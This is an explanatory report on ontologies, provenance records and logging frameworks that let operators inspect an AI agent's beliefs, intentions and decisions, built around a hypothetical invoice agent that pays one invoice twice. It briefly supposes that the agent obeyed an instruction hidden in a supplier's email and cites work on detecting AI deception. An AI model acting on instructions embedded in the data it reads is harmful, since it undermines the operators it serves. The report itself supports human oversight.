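# Semantic frameworks for making the cognition of AI systems open to human inspection

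## What it means to expose a machine's cognition

A semantic framework for an AI system uses terms with fixed meanings to describe what the system believes, aims at, infers and decides, so that a person can query the description and reason from it. This matters in practice because companies now give work to agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses an action, calls a software tool to carry it out, reads the result and chooses again, often for many steps with nobody watching.

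Suppose that such an agent handles a company's supplier invoices, and that the operator, the person who supervises it and can stop it, finds that it has paid invoice 4471 twice. The log is in order and records a mailbox search, a lookup in the supplier database and a call to the payment tool, each with its time, input and result. It doesn't record why the agent paid again, and it is consistent with at least three explanations. If the agent relied on a stale note that the first payment had failed, the operator should repair its memory. If it mistook a line in the supplier's email for an instruction, its handling of email needs work. If it was simply clearing the queue and never looked for an earlier payment, the fault lies in its goals.

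Agent logs usually record model calls, tool calls, reads and writes of memory, and decision branches, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds large language models (LLMs). OpenTelemetry, a common format for such records, stores each operation as a "span" with a start time, an end time, a parent operation and tags. Spans do not capture the reasoning behind an operation, as *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out, and a stale memory at step 3 may not cause a visible failure until step 18. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and counted a log as recording reasoning only if it contained an explicit plan or rationale. Prompts, responses and visible actions did not qualify. They also warn that entries in two logs can mean different things even when the logs share a format.

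Some newer logging software, such as *AgentTrace* (2026), separates cognitive records from operational and contextual ones. That helps, but someone still has to decide what counts as a belief or a goal, and how to tell whether an entry is correct.

### The four parts of a semantic framework

A framework that settles those matters has four parts. The first is a vocabulary of defined terms, such as "belief" and "goal". The second is a rule of application, which determines when a term is true of the system, for instance "the agent believes whatever is in its table of current facts". The third is a record of what the rule yielded on a particular run, such as the entry that at 14:04 the agent believed invoice 4471 was unpaid. The fourth is a way to query the record, so that the operator can find which belief led to the payment without reading all of it. This division is the report's own analysis,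 not an established definition, and it helps show what a given proposal leaves out.

An ordinary log keeps a record that people can query, but it has no terms for mental states. The BDI Ontology, a formal vocabulary of beliefs, desires and intentions, provides such terms, but its users still have to work out when a given system has those states. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed thought logs, which are running lists of what a system believes and wants. Their usefulness depends on the rule for deriving the entries from a neural network, and rules for applying mental terms to a system are usually the hard part.

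### Basic terms

The vocabulary and the record often use a format from the Semantic Web, a family of techniques for publishing data that programs can interpret. Its basic unit is the triple, a statement with a subject, a relation and an object, such as *agent7 – intends – payInvoice4471*. An ontology is a formal list of kinds of things and relations, with rules. The invoice agent's ontology might include the rule that every payment is a restricted action. An automated reasoner is a program that applies such rules to triples and derives new ones. From *payInvoice4471 – is a – payment*, it derives that *payInvoice4471* is a restricted action. Designers specify and test an ontology with competency questions, which it must be able to answer, such as "Which belief gave the agent a reason to pay?" If the ontology has no relation between beliefs and intentions, no query can return the answer, and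 the designer knows to add one.

Other terms apply to neural networks. A language model is a network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. After "the invoice is now", it might give "overdue" a high probability. The network computes this in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. An activation is the list of numbers that the network holds at one layer while it processes one piece of input. For the word "overdue", the list might begin 0.12, −1.70, 0.03 and continue for thousands of entries, none of them labelled. Reasoning text is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, such as "The ledger shows no payment for 4471, so I should pay it." This sentence reads like a belief followed by an intention, but it may not describe how the payment came about. A description is called faithful if it matches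 the process that produced the behaviour.

### Describing a machine by what it knows and wants

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave one of the two classic accounts of why anyone would apply words like "belief" to a machine in *Intentional Systems* (1971). He considers a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could follow the program's instructions and assume that every part works as designed, which Dennett calls the design stance, or trace the electrical states of the hardware, which he calls the physical stance. Neither was practical even in 1971, because the best chess programs had grown too complex for their own designers to predict from the code. The player can instead work out which move is most rational, given the goals of chess and the information the machine has, and expect that move. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, in which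 the information serves as the machine's beliefs and the goals serve as its desires.

Dennett treats the choice of stance as pragmatic. Someone playing against a computer does well with the intentional stance, someone redesigning its program needs the design stance, and someone repairing the machine needs the physical stance. Whether the computer "really" has beliefs does not affect the prediction.

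He also acknowledges that predictions of this kind fail wherever the design is less than optimal, and that ascriptions of belief and desire depend on each other. For example, a second payment by the invoice agent is consistent with a belief that the invoice is unpaid and a desire to settle debts, or with a belief that it is paid and a desire to enrich the supplier. The observer cannot tell which is right from behaviour alone, and has to assume something about what the system is for.

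Allen Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, turned a similar idea into a claim about how computers are organised. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980), the first presidential address of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1982, starts from the levels at which engineers already describe a computer: devices, circuits, logic, and programs made of symbols. Each level has its own medium and laws, and each reduces to the one below. Newell proposed another level above the symbols, with knowledge as its medium. The system at this level is an agent that has knowledge, goals and a body with which it can act. Its behaviour follows one law, the principle of rationality: if the agent knows that an action leads to one of its goals, it selects that action.

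The principle needs a supplementary rule when the agent has more than one goal. If $A_1$ is the set of actions that achieve goal 1 and $A_2$ the set that achieve goal 2, Newell's rule is that the agent selects from the intersection, $A_1 \cap A_2$. For example, if a bank transfer or a cheque would settle the invoice by Friday, and a transfer or a delay would keep fees low, the agent makes the transfer. When the intersection is empty, the rule does not select an action. Newell considers the usual repairs, such as preferences among goals and expected values, and concludes that no principle of this sort determines the action in every situation. He therefore calls the knowledge level a "radical approximation" that needs a description in symbols alongside it.

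Newell saw that he and Dennett were describing the same class of systems, but he held that the levels exist in the machine, whereas Dennett located the stance in the observer. Newell also conceded that the knowledge level assumes an internal state can be about an invoice without explaining how it comes to be. He thought the explanation lay in the symbols and the mechanisms beneath them.

Dennett's criterion has recently become something that researchers can measure in language models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case they asked for 16 different outputs, some of them probability estimates and some decisions or bets. They then supposed that one hidden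 number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16. For a yes-or-no decision $j$ the assumed relation is

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z)$$

where $\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, $a_j = 1$ means "yes", and $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are constants fitted for that decision. The test is whether a value of $z$ inferred from some of a model's answers predicts the rest.

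For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons, but they did much worse for weaker models. Letting $z$ be a pair of numbers instead of one brought no detectable gain, which is good evidence that a single degree of belief was enough. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's inferred belief shifts as it reasons through a case, so a record of beliefs should describe a particular run, not the model in general.

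These were narrow problems, each with a single yes-or-no unknown. The stance is harder to apply elsewhere. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts Dennett's criterion but argues that language models are often harder cases than people or animals, because their apparent beliefs change easily with context and they readily treat a description of a situation as a cue to play a role. The stance also has a limit that better prediction cannot remove. Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ entirely from outputs, so an operator can use it to predict what the model will probably do next, but not to identify what inside the network produced those outputs.

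### Designed meanings and discovered meanings

How hard it is to get from prediction to mechanism depends on how the system was made. In a system built from symbols, a programmer creates a data structure such as *unpaid(4471)* and writes the procedures that use it. Newell argued that a structure represents something because of everything the program does with it. A variable named "belief" that no procedure reads is therefore not a belief in any useful sense. But the designer controls both the name and the procedures, and an inspector can check the name against the procedures by reading the code.

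Nobody makes that assignment in a neural network. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs are good, and whatever the activations stand for emerges during training. Dave Raggett (2022), a web standards engineer, gave the example of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. He wrote that deep learning discovers its own representation, spread across the network, and scales much better than hand-written representations, which also cope badly with imprecise, context-dependent knowledge. These weaknesses are a large part of why symbolic systems, though legible, did not become the general-purpose assistants that people use today.

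The rule of application is part of the design in a symbolic system, but for a network it is an empirical hypothesis, such as "this pattern of activation means that the model takes the invoice to be unpaid". The hypothesis can be wrong even when the network is working perfectly, so the researcher has to test it, for example by changing the pattern and seeing whether the payment changes too.

Many agents combine a neural network with stored natural-language records. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents whose designers intend these records to function as the agent's beliefs and desires, and argues that, on a wide range of philosophical theories, such agents can have both. An operator can read the records directly, which is an advantage over activations. But the network determines how each sentence is used, and by Newell's test that use gives the sentence its meaning. A note reading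 "never pay an invoice twice" does not constrain the agent if the network does not use it.

### The dispute in the W3C group

People who work on web standards have argued over the same divide. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes technical standards for the web, hosts community groups that do not require W3C membership. One of these, the W3C AI KR Community Group, works on knowledge representation, the practice of writing down information in a form that a program can use. It began in 2018 on the assumption that any kind of explainability requires explicit, shared knowledge representation. Its founder and chair, Paola Di Maio, sharpened this assumption in *New Postulate formulation on AI KR* (2019), proposing that every machine learning algorithm should have a corresponding expression in natural language or some other symbolic form. As worded, this requires rather little, since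 a textbook account of how a network learns would satisfy it without explaining the double payment.

In June 2024, Di Maio (2024) repeated to the group's mailing list the proposal that there cannot be AI explainability without knowledge representation. Raggett (2024) answered that this sounded somewhat circular because it presumed agreement on what explainability is. He noted that people explain themselves to each other's satisfaction although the workings of their brains are inscrutable, and that developers were trying to get language models to do the same. He suggested that knowledge representation matters more for the models used in explanations than for the internals of an AI system. Di Maio (2024) maintained in reply that in classical AI the representation *is* the AI, and that the representation in a network's hidden layers is fundamental to explaining machine learning. Milton Ponson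 (2024) sided with Raggett, provided that the models were visible and showed how the system's inputs give rise to its outputs.

Di Maio's claim holds for the systems it came from, where the terms of the explanation are also the parts of the mechanism. It is too strong as a claim about all AI, because people do explain neural networks using models built for the purpose. Symbolic form is also not enough to make an explanation good, and Raggett had earlier given proofs from a logic engine as an example of poor explanation. Raggett judges an explanation by how effective it is for its audience, but an account that has nothing to do with what happened can still satisfy an audience. An operator who wants to prevent a third payment needs the actual cause. Ponson's condition partly meets this need, because anyone can check a model of inputs and outputs against the system's behaviour, but two quite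 different mechanisms can produce the same outputs.

The W3C AI KR Community Group's output has been modest. *AI KR CG First Report* (Di Maio, 2022) reported in August 2022 that the group had 70 members, "mostly lurking", who had not yet agreed on any deliverables. By 2026 its list of deliverables had headings for the alignment of agent ontologies, voice AI, WebMCP (a browser interface through which web pages offer tools to agents) and a guide to Solid, a system for personal data on the web. In July Di Maio (2026) invited comments on two more technical notes. Unless marked otherwise, the listed documents are Community Group Drafts, which are not W3C standards or on the track to become standards. W3C's hosting of the group does not imply endorsement.

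*Agent Ontology Alignment* (Di Maio, 2026) is the draft closest to the present subject. It maps a vocabulary for an agent's capabilities and intents onto another for interactions and norms, and declares the relation *hasIntent* in one equivalent to *hasGoal* in the other. From the triple *agent1 – hasIntent – summarizeDocument* in its worked example, a reasoner can derive that the agent has summarising the document as a goal. But the example also includes *summarizeDocument – hasGoal – summaryGoal*, which the same equivalence turns into an intent that itself has an intent. The draft asks reviewers to look for faulty correspondences, and this is probably one. Fixed meanings make such an error easy to find, but they don't help establish whether a running agent ever had the intent to summarise anything, because the draft contains no rule for identifying an intent in a system.

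## A vocabulary for beliefs, desires and intentions

To identify an intention in a running agent, a person must know what counts as one. Designers of agent software mostly adopted the account of intention developed by Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford University. This account underlies the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which explains an agent's actions by what it takes to be true, what it wants and what it has committed to doing.

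### Why intentions are separate from desires

Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* rejects the view, which several philosophers had defended, that an intention is just a certain combination of desires and beliefs. On that view, the invoice agent's intention to make a bank transfer would consist only of wanting invoice 4471 settled and believing that the transfer will settle it. Bratman wrote that "we are planning creatures" who often settle in advance what to do later. His book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) develops this idea into a theory that treats intentions as elements of partial plans. For example, someone can want to go to the cinema and also want to stay at home that evening. Once they intend to go, they have settled that question and only have to work out which film to see and how to get there.

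*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) starts from the fact that deliberation takes time. Decision theory assumed an agent that compares a given set of options and picks the best. Planning programs searched for a sequence of actions that would reach a goal, and usually relied on the world staying the same while they searched. But the longer a real agent deliberates, the more likely it is that a change in the world will invalidate its starting assumptions. Bratman and colleagues proposed that an agent's existing plans should limit how much further reasoning it has to do.

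Their example is an agent who has decided to attend a meeting. She no longer needs to weigh everything she could do with the afternoon. She works out how to get there, ignores options that would make her miss it, and plans the rest of the day assuming she will be there.

Plans can do this job only if they are consistent with each other and with the agent's beliefs, so that she could carry them all out if those beliefs were true. They also have to be fairly stable, because an agent who keeps reopening her plans saves no effort. And they should be partial, since she can't foresee everything. She can decide to buy a book today and leave open which route to take and which credit card to use, but she has to fill in the missing steps in time. Leaving steps open also helps her avoid conflicts between plans. A plan to spend all her cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy the book with cash, but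 not with a plan merely to buy the book. Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency* describes such conditions as norms, so an agent can violate them and still have plans.

In the design that Bratman and colleagues sketch, new options come from reasoning about how to complete a plan or from changes in the surroundings. A compatibility filter removes options that conflict with existing plans, and the agent deliberates only about the rest. The filter alone would make plans impossible to revise, so a filter override mechanism lists the conditions under which the agent deliberates about an incompatible option anyway. This mechanism has to be sensitive enough that the agent responds to important new information, but not so sensitive that it constantly reconsiders its plans.

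This suggests another way the invoice agent could have paid twice. Suppose it adopted a plan in the morning to pay, and at noon a message arrived saying that a colleague had already paid. If the message didn't lead the agent to reconsider its plan, it would have paid in the afternoon. Its beliefs at that point could all have been true, but it would still have had an intention it no longer had a reason for. An operator could see this only in a record that lists intentions separately from beliefs and shows when each one began.

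According to *Planning Agents*, the first implemented BDI architecture was the Procedural Reasoning System, which Georgeff and Lansky described in 1987. Many agent platforms followed, each with its own way of storing beliefs and plans.

### The BDI Ontology

Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025) set out a vocabulary that does not depend on any one of these platforms in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*. They released it in November 2025, and the *Journal of Web Semantics* has since published the paper, according to CNR-IRCrES's notice *Articolo su "Journal of Web Semantics"* (2026). The BDI Ontology has 22 classes (kinds of things) and 71 object properties (relations between things). Its 547 axioms include 288 logical statements that a reasoner can use and 167 annotations for human readers.

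The ontology's main division is between states, which persist, and processes, which unfold over time. A belief exists in full at every moment the agent holds it, whereas forming a belief happens in stages. The ontology therefore has classes for beliefs, desires and intentions, and a matching class of process for each. A process can generate, modify or suppress a state. This lets an operator ask what the agent believed and, separately, how it came to believe it.

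A few relations connect the states. The invoice agent's belief that 4471 is overdue *motivates* a desire to settle it. Its belief that the account holds enough money *supports* an intention to pay today, and that intention *fulfils* the desire. In the ontology, "fulfils" means that the intention serves the desire, although in ordinary English only the payment would fulfil the desire. A justification, such as the result of a ledger lookup, *justifies* a state by giving the evidence or rationale for it.

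The axioms state which of these connections must exist. For example,

$$\text{Intention} \sqsubseteq \exists\,\text{fulfils}.\text{Desire}$$

means that every intention fulfils at least one desire. Some of the axioms are stronger than they should be. Two of them require every belief to motivate at least one desire and support at least one intention. If the invoice agent believes that a supplier's office is in Leeds, and never makes any use of this, a reasoner will still conclude that the belief motivates some unnamed desire.

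Each mental state also refers to a world state, which Zuppiroli and colleagues define as a situation described independently of any agent's point of view. This works well for true beliefs. But if the agent wrongly believes that 4471 is unpaid, there is no situation for the belief to refer to. Whoever writes the record must either link the belief to the actual situation and explain the error in a comment, or invent a world state that never existed. Zuppiroli and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs may not match reality, but none of their published axioms provides a relation for the mismatch. This is a real weakness for operators, who often look for false beliefs after a mistake.

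The vocabulary treats time more carefully. One relation gives the time when a state or process occurs, and another gives the period for which it is valid. A period has exactly one start and at most one end, so a record can show that the agent has believed 4471 to be unpaid since 09:00 and still does. If the bank confirmed payment at 11:30, the operator can see that the belief is out of date.

Zuppiroli and colleagues class goals as descriptions rather than mental states, so that several agents can share the same goal. They also separate a plan from its execution, and a planned task from the action that carries it out. An operator can use this distinction to find that one planned payment led to two actual payments.

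To decide what the ontology had to cover, they wrote stories about a computer science student named Mark. In one, Mark believes that he has passed all his exams, learns that he failed one, and changes his plans to prepare for a resit. From these stories they derived 18 competency questions in four groups.

| Group | Number of questions | What an operator could ask about the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
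| World, agents and mental entities | 5 | Which beliefs, desires and intentions does it hold, and what situation is each one about? |
| Dynamics of mental states | 6 | Which belief motivated the desire to pay? Which process generated the intention, and what triggered that process? |
| Goals and planning | 4 | Which plan did the intention specify, and in what order did its tasks come? |
| Temporal reasoning | 3 | Which beliefs were valid at 14:04, and how did they change afterwards? |

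The developers tested the ontology against these questions using SPARQL, the standard query language for triples. Passing such a test means that the vocabulary can express the answer. A particular record may still not contain the right answer, as the developers' own examples show.

### Records written by a language model

Zuppiroli and colleagues tested whether the ontology helps a language model reason about mental states. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and a Microsoft dataset of more than 10,000 to-do items labelled with where and when people usually do them. They kept 47 items on which the annotators largely agreed and built 13 test cases by hand. Nine cases tested inference, mainly detecting contradictions, and four tested whether the model could write a coherent description in triples. GPT-4o attempted each case with and without the ontology in its prompt.

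With the ontology, the model found contradictions in two of the nine inference cases that it had missed without it. In the other seven, it reached the same conclusions either way. One of the two cases listed three items: checking into a hotel while at home, buying water filters while at work, and holding a workflow meeting in a public place. The model rejected the hotel item both with and without the ontology. It rejected the water filters only with the ontology, which isn't obviously an improvement, because people can order water filters from their desks. Zuppiroli and colleagues call the ontology's contribution "selective" and say that it did not systematically improve every case in this small sample. A difference in two cases out of nine could easily be luck, and the result is weak evidence about newer models.

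For the hotel item, GPT-4o wrote triples describing an agent that believes it is at home, desires to do something suited to its location, and intends not to check in. The triples also include a plan, a justification and a period of validity. But GPT-4o wrote the relation between the intention and the desire as *fulfills*, while the ontology's property is *fulfils*. A query using the ontology's property to find the desire that the intention fulfils would therefore return nothing, though a person reading the triples would hardly notice the difference.

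Another example starts with a notification that a friend has requested $250. Written out with the ontology's relations, the case should look like this:

| Statement | Competency question it answers |
|---|---|
| The notification is a world state, and the agent's belief refers to it. | What is the belief about? |
| A belief process generates the belief that the friend has requested $250. | Which process generated the belief? |
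| The belief motivates a desire to pay the friend. | Which belief motivated the desire? |
| The desire triggers an intention process. | What triggered the process? |
| The intention process generates an intention to send $250. | Which process generated the intention? |
| The intention fulfils the desire. | Which desire does the intention fulfil? |

The published triples also go from the notification to a belief, a desire and an intention. However, they include these two statements:

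*Intention_B – triggers – Intention_process*

*Intention_process – generates – Intention_B*

Together they mean that the intention triggered the process that created it, which is impossible. The trigger was presumably meant to be the desire. But the ontology allows each statement, because an intention is a mental entity, any mental entity may trigger a process, and an intention process may generate an intention. No published axiom rules out the combination, so a reasoner would accept it. An operator who asked what had triggered the decision to pay would immediately be told that it was the intention to pay.

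The record has other faults that a reasoner would not detect. Zuppiroli and colleagues write that it shows when a mental entity was generated, yet none of the processes has a timestamp. An axiom requires every mental entity to have a time, but Semantic Web reasoners treat missing information as unknown, not false. If an intention has no time, a reasoner infers that one exists but was not recorded, and reports no error. The same happens with the plan that every intention is supposed to specify, which is also missing.

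In the published triples, the notification triggers a mental process, although an axiom allows only mental entities to do so. The triple seems sensible and the axiom too narrow, since Mark's exam result sets off a change of belief in the developers' own story. Unless another axiom rules it out, a reasoner will infer from the triple that the notification is itself a mental entity, rather than report an error.

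The content of the desire and the intention appears only in text labels for human readers, so a program can detect that the agent has an intention but can't search for intentions to pay more than $200.

Additional checks would easily catch most of these faults. One query could look for any state that triggers the process that generated it, and a separate check could treat missing times as errors. But passing these checks would not make the record true of a real system. GPT-4o wrote the triples after reading the ontology and a short description of the case. The agent that receives the notification is imaginary, and nobody derived the triples from GPT-4o's activations.

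### Beliefs that drive the program

The situation is different when a program acts on the same beliefs that it records. SEMAS, a platform for BDI agents that Longo, Paolillo and colleagues describe in *Bridging BDI Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web*, works this way. It retrieves triples from a database, turns them into beliefs in the agent's knowledge base, applies rules to them, and can turn the results back into triples. The rules have the form

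*belief / conditions >> plan*

When an event adds the belief on the left, the agent checks whether the conditions are among its other beliefs. If they are, it carries out the plan, which may call a function or add and remove beliefs.

Longo and colleagues tried SEMAS on academic careers, using a database of up to 100,000 triples about scholars in Italy. The agent's knowledge base initially contained the current affiliation of a real, unnamed scholar and two hypothetical job offers from other institutions. The researchers then invoked the desire to become a leading author in finance. Neither institution employed a leading author in that field, so the agent used its rules to look for one whose staff had at least written papers with such an author. One qualified, and the agent accepted its offer, deleted the old affiliation and both offers, and added the new affiliation.

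In this system, the word "belief" applies to whatever is in the agent's knowledge base. An operator can test whether a belief affected the agent's choice by deleting it and running the program again. For example, if they delete the offer from the chosen institution, the rule can no longer select that institution. The record of beliefs is faithful because the rules use those entries, but no one can say the same of the triples that GPT-4o wrote. Researchers have also developed algorithms that use such structures to explain a BDI agent's actions.

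Desires and intentions are harder to inspect in SEMAS. Longo, Paolillo and Ceriani explain in *T2B2T* that they left both out of the platform's own ontology because desires are implicit in the agent's plans, and intentions in the stack of plans in progress. This is reasonable for a programmer, but an operator who wants to know what the agent intends has to look at the program's run-time state instead of simply querying the triples. Zuppiroli and colleagues report using the BDI Ontology within SEMAS to represent beliefs, desires and intentions, which would help with this.

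An agent can also destroy the evidence for its decisions when it changes its beliefs. In the careers example, the offer was part of the reason for the move, but the agent deleted it as soon as it had accepted. Someone who inspects the knowledge base afterwards finds the new affiliation but not the offer. To explain the move, they need a history of the beliefs with start and end times, the kind of record that the BDI Ontology's questions about time require. Timing also causes problems during a run. Longo, Paolillo and Ceriani point out that if one agent updates a shared database while another is still reading from it, the second agent's beliefs depend on which operation finishes first, so they use a queue to control the order.

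A faithful record of an agent's beliefs can contain false ones. SEMAS treats anything missing from the knowledge base as false, whereas Semantic Web systems usually treat it as unknown. Rules often need to treat missing facts as false. An invoice agent, for example, would never pay anything if it could not conclude that no payment had been made. But if it failed to retrieve the record of an earlier payment, it would conclude that there was none and pay again. The operator could at least see the false belief and trace it to the failed lookup.

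### Earlier ontologies of mind

Some predecessors of the BDI Ontology described in more detail how mental states depend on each other. Ferrario and Oltramari (2004), in *Towards a Computational Ontology of Mind*, distinguish a mental state from the mental object it is about. When the invoice agent believes that invoice 4471 is unpaid, it is in a state of belief, and the object of that state is an internal representation of the invoice as unpaid. The object of a belief can outlast the state, remaining in memory while the agent attends to something else, whereas desires and intentions last only as long as the states that are about them.

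They then define each kind of object by its origin. A belief depends directly on a percept, a desire on a belief, and an intention on a desire. One thing depends on another, in this sense, if it can exist only when the other existed earlier. This condition would have exposed the error in the payment example, because an intention can't have existed before it began and so can't depend on itself. The definitions also impose a rather rigid order. An agent that perceives an alarm and immediately wants to leave the building must, by definition, have formed a belief first.

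Ferrario and Oltramari acknowledge that their ontology leaves out mental processes, mental states about other mental states, and the relation between mental objects and the things outside the agent that they represent. They adopt Dennett's intentional stance and set aside whether a machine's internal states are comparable to human beliefs. Their ontology also does not address whether a neural network has beliefs at all.

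Toyoshima, Barton and Grenier (2020), in *Foundations for an Ontology of Belief, Desire and Intention*, start from the observation that people have beliefs while asleep. They treat a standing belief as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, which exists even if the glass never breaks. The disposition manifests as an occurrent belief, the mental process of taking something to be the case. Desires have the same two forms. An intention is a disposition to act that results from a decision process containing at least one occurrent belief and one occurrent desire.

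Their example is a man named John who feels cold. He believes that pressing a button will turn on his heater, but this belief is inactive on a warm day. On a cold day, the belief and his desire to be warm both become active and lead to a decision, which gives him an intention to press the button. Sudden paralysis, for example, could still prevent him from acting on it. If he wants to save energy more than he wants to be warm, his desire for warmth is active but doesn't lead to an intention.

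The distinction between standing and active beliefs is useful for software agents. A note in the invoice agent's memory that 4471 was paid on Monday is like a standing belief. The operator needs to know whether the agent consulted it before paying again. The BDI Ontology can express part of this through its *reasonsUpon* relation, which links a process to the states it used.

Toyoshima and colleagues also note that their axioms rule out a view held by some philosophers, that a moral belief can move a person to act without any desire. They require every intention to come from a process that includes a desire, although they show how to weaken this requirement. The BDI Ontology similarly requires every intention to fulfil a desire. If the invoice agent pays only because it follows a fixed rule, a reasoner will still infer that it has a desire, so an operator should not take that desire as a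 finding about the agent.

### What the vocabularies leave out

None of the three ontologies can represent degrees of belief. An agent either believes that 4471 is unpaid or it doesn't, and the record can't show that it was 60 per cent sure. This is a serious omission for language models, since Smolin and Wilder could predict many of their models' decisions from a single inferred probability. Recording both kinds of belief would fit *Belief In Psyontology* (2020), which draws on cognitive psychology to argue that people have all-or-nothing beliefs and graded ones, with neither kind more basic. Adding a number to each belief would be technically easy, but it would take more work to decide what the number means and how to obtain it.

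All three also give little detail about the internal structure of what an agent believes or wants. Ferrario and Oltramari include mental objects but do not analyse them into parts. Zuppiroli and colleagues allow one belief to be part of another, so that an agent can change its belief about a meeting's room while keeping its belief about the time, but their examples put the actual content in labels and comments. Toyoshima and colleagues discuss content only briefly, and Toyoshima and Barton later outlined a project to address it in *Foundations for a Realist Ontology of Mental Representation*.

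The most surprising gap is the lack of axioms about conflicting intentions, given how much weight Bratman puts on consistent plans. Ferrario and Oltramari have no such axiom, and Zuppiroli and colleagues published none. Toyoshima and colleagues don't cover these conflicts either, and they say that weighing competing desires is beyond the scope of their paper. A record could state that the invoice agent intends both to pay 4471 today and to withhold all payments to that supplier until an audit is complete, and it would violate none of their axioms. For a program to detect the clash, the record would have to give the supplier, action and date of each intention as separate statements that the program can compare.

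## Recording what an agent did and what it drew on

To decide whether the invoice agent believed that invoice 4471 was unpaid, an operator needs evidence, and the easiest to collect is a record of what the agent read, ran and produced before it paid. This kind of record is called provenance. It covers what produced an item, from which inputs, when and on whose behalf.

### The PROV model

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines a general model for provenance, usually called PROV. It is a W3C Recommendation, meaning that W3C's members have reviewed it and its director has endorsed it, unlike the drafts of the AI KR Community Group. PROV describes the world in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is anything with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity takes place over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity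 or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or running software. This is broader than the usual sense of "AI agent", so the accounts department that uses the invoice agent counts as an agent too.

Three relations do most of the work:

- *used* links an activity to an entity that it began to make use of.
- *wasGeneratedBy* links an entity to the activity that finished producing it.
- *wasDerivedFrom* links an entity to an earlier one that it transforms, updates or builds on.

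All the names are in the past tense because PROV describes what happened, not what may or will happen.

Because an entity has "fixed aspects", a thing that changes can be recorded as more than one entity. In W3C's example, a car driven from Boston to Cambridge can be one entity in Boston and another in Cambridge. Likewise, a note in the invoice agent's memory can be one entity before an edit and another afterwards. A record built this way keeps the old version, so it would have preserved the job offer that the SEMAS agent deleted.

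Here is a PROV record of the step in which the invoice agent paid:

| Statement | What happened |
|---|---|
| *supplierRecord – wasGeneratedBy – supplierLookup* | The lookup tool returned the supplier's bank details. |
| *prompt7 – wasDerivedFrom – supplierRecord* | The agent's software copied the details into the prompt. |
| *prompt7 – wasDerivedFrom – supplierEmail* | It also copied in an email from the supplier. |
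| *prompt7 – wasDerivedFrom – memoryNote* | It also copied in a note from the agent's memory. |
| *modelCall7 – used – prompt7* | The language model processed the prompt. |
| *response7 – wasGeneratedBy – modelCall7* | The model wrote a request to pay invoice 4471. |
| *payment7 – used – response7* | The payment tool carried out the request. |
| *receipt7 – wasGeneratedBy – payment7* | The payment produced a receipt. |

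Two more statements would record who was responsible: *payment7 – wasAssociatedWith – invoiceAgent* and *invoiceAgent – actedOnBehalfOf – accountsDepartment*. W3C specifies that whoever delegates a task keeps some responsibility for its outcome.

An operator who has only the receipt can ask for everything behind it with one SPARQL query:

```
SELECT ?source WHERE {
  :receipt7 (prov:wasGeneratedBy | prov:used | prov:wasDerivedFrom)+ ?source
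}
```

The plus sign makes the database follow any of the three relations, one or more times. On this record the query returns eight items: the payment, the response, the model call, the prompt, the bank details, the lookup, the email and the note. An ordinary log might contain all eight, but the operator would have to work out from the timestamps which ones belonged together.

### PROV-AGENT

PROV has no terms for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) added them for scientific work at Oak Ridge and Argonne, two US national laboratories. It took some of its terms from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets programs offer tools and data to language models.

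Each new class is a special case of a PROV class. In the record above, the invoice agent becomes an *AIAgent*, the model call an *AIModelInvocation* and the payment an *AgentTool*, which is one run of a tool. The prompt becomes a *Prompt* and the response a *ResponseData*. Another class, *AIModel*, holds the model's name, its provider and settings such as temperature, which controls how much its outputs vary. PROV's relation *wasInformedBy* links the payment to the model call, meaning that the payment used something the call generated. Ordinary computing tasks go into the same graph, so a query can trace a path from a sensor reading through a model call to a later simulation.

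Developers collect these records by adding a line above each tool's code and sending model calls through a wrapper. The line captures the tool's inputs and outputs, and the wrapper captures the prompt, the response and the model's settings. Calls to a tool without the added line are missing from the graph.

The test case was a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge. Sensors measure each layer as the machine prints it, a physics model simulates several ways to print the next layer, and a program scores each option. An agent then sends the scores to GPT-4o, which picks an option. Each decision is an input to the next, so an error can spread through a print of up to thousands of layers. The live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, and Souza and colleagues ran their queries on a workflow that imitates the planned one.

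The paper gives five example queries. One asks for the prompt and response behind a surprising decision at layer 2, which the graph can answer in a few steps. Another asks where faulty data came from and how it spread. The graph is less informative for this query than it looks, because every decision uses the one before. A forward search from layer 2 of a 1,000-layer print returns all 998 later decisions, including any that would have been the same without the error. A backward search returns everything upstream of the fault, and the engineer still has to find the cause among the results.

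Operators can also ask the database questions in ordinary English through a chat window. The evaluation by Souza and colleagues shows only that such queries are possible. It gives one example and no figures for how often the answers are right, how much the recording slows a workflow, or what share of an agent's actions it captures.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

Companies can already get similar records from commercial products. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* lists VS Code Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Claude Code as coding assistants that export data in the OpenTelemetry format. Copilot exports full traces, while Claude Code's support for traces is in beta.

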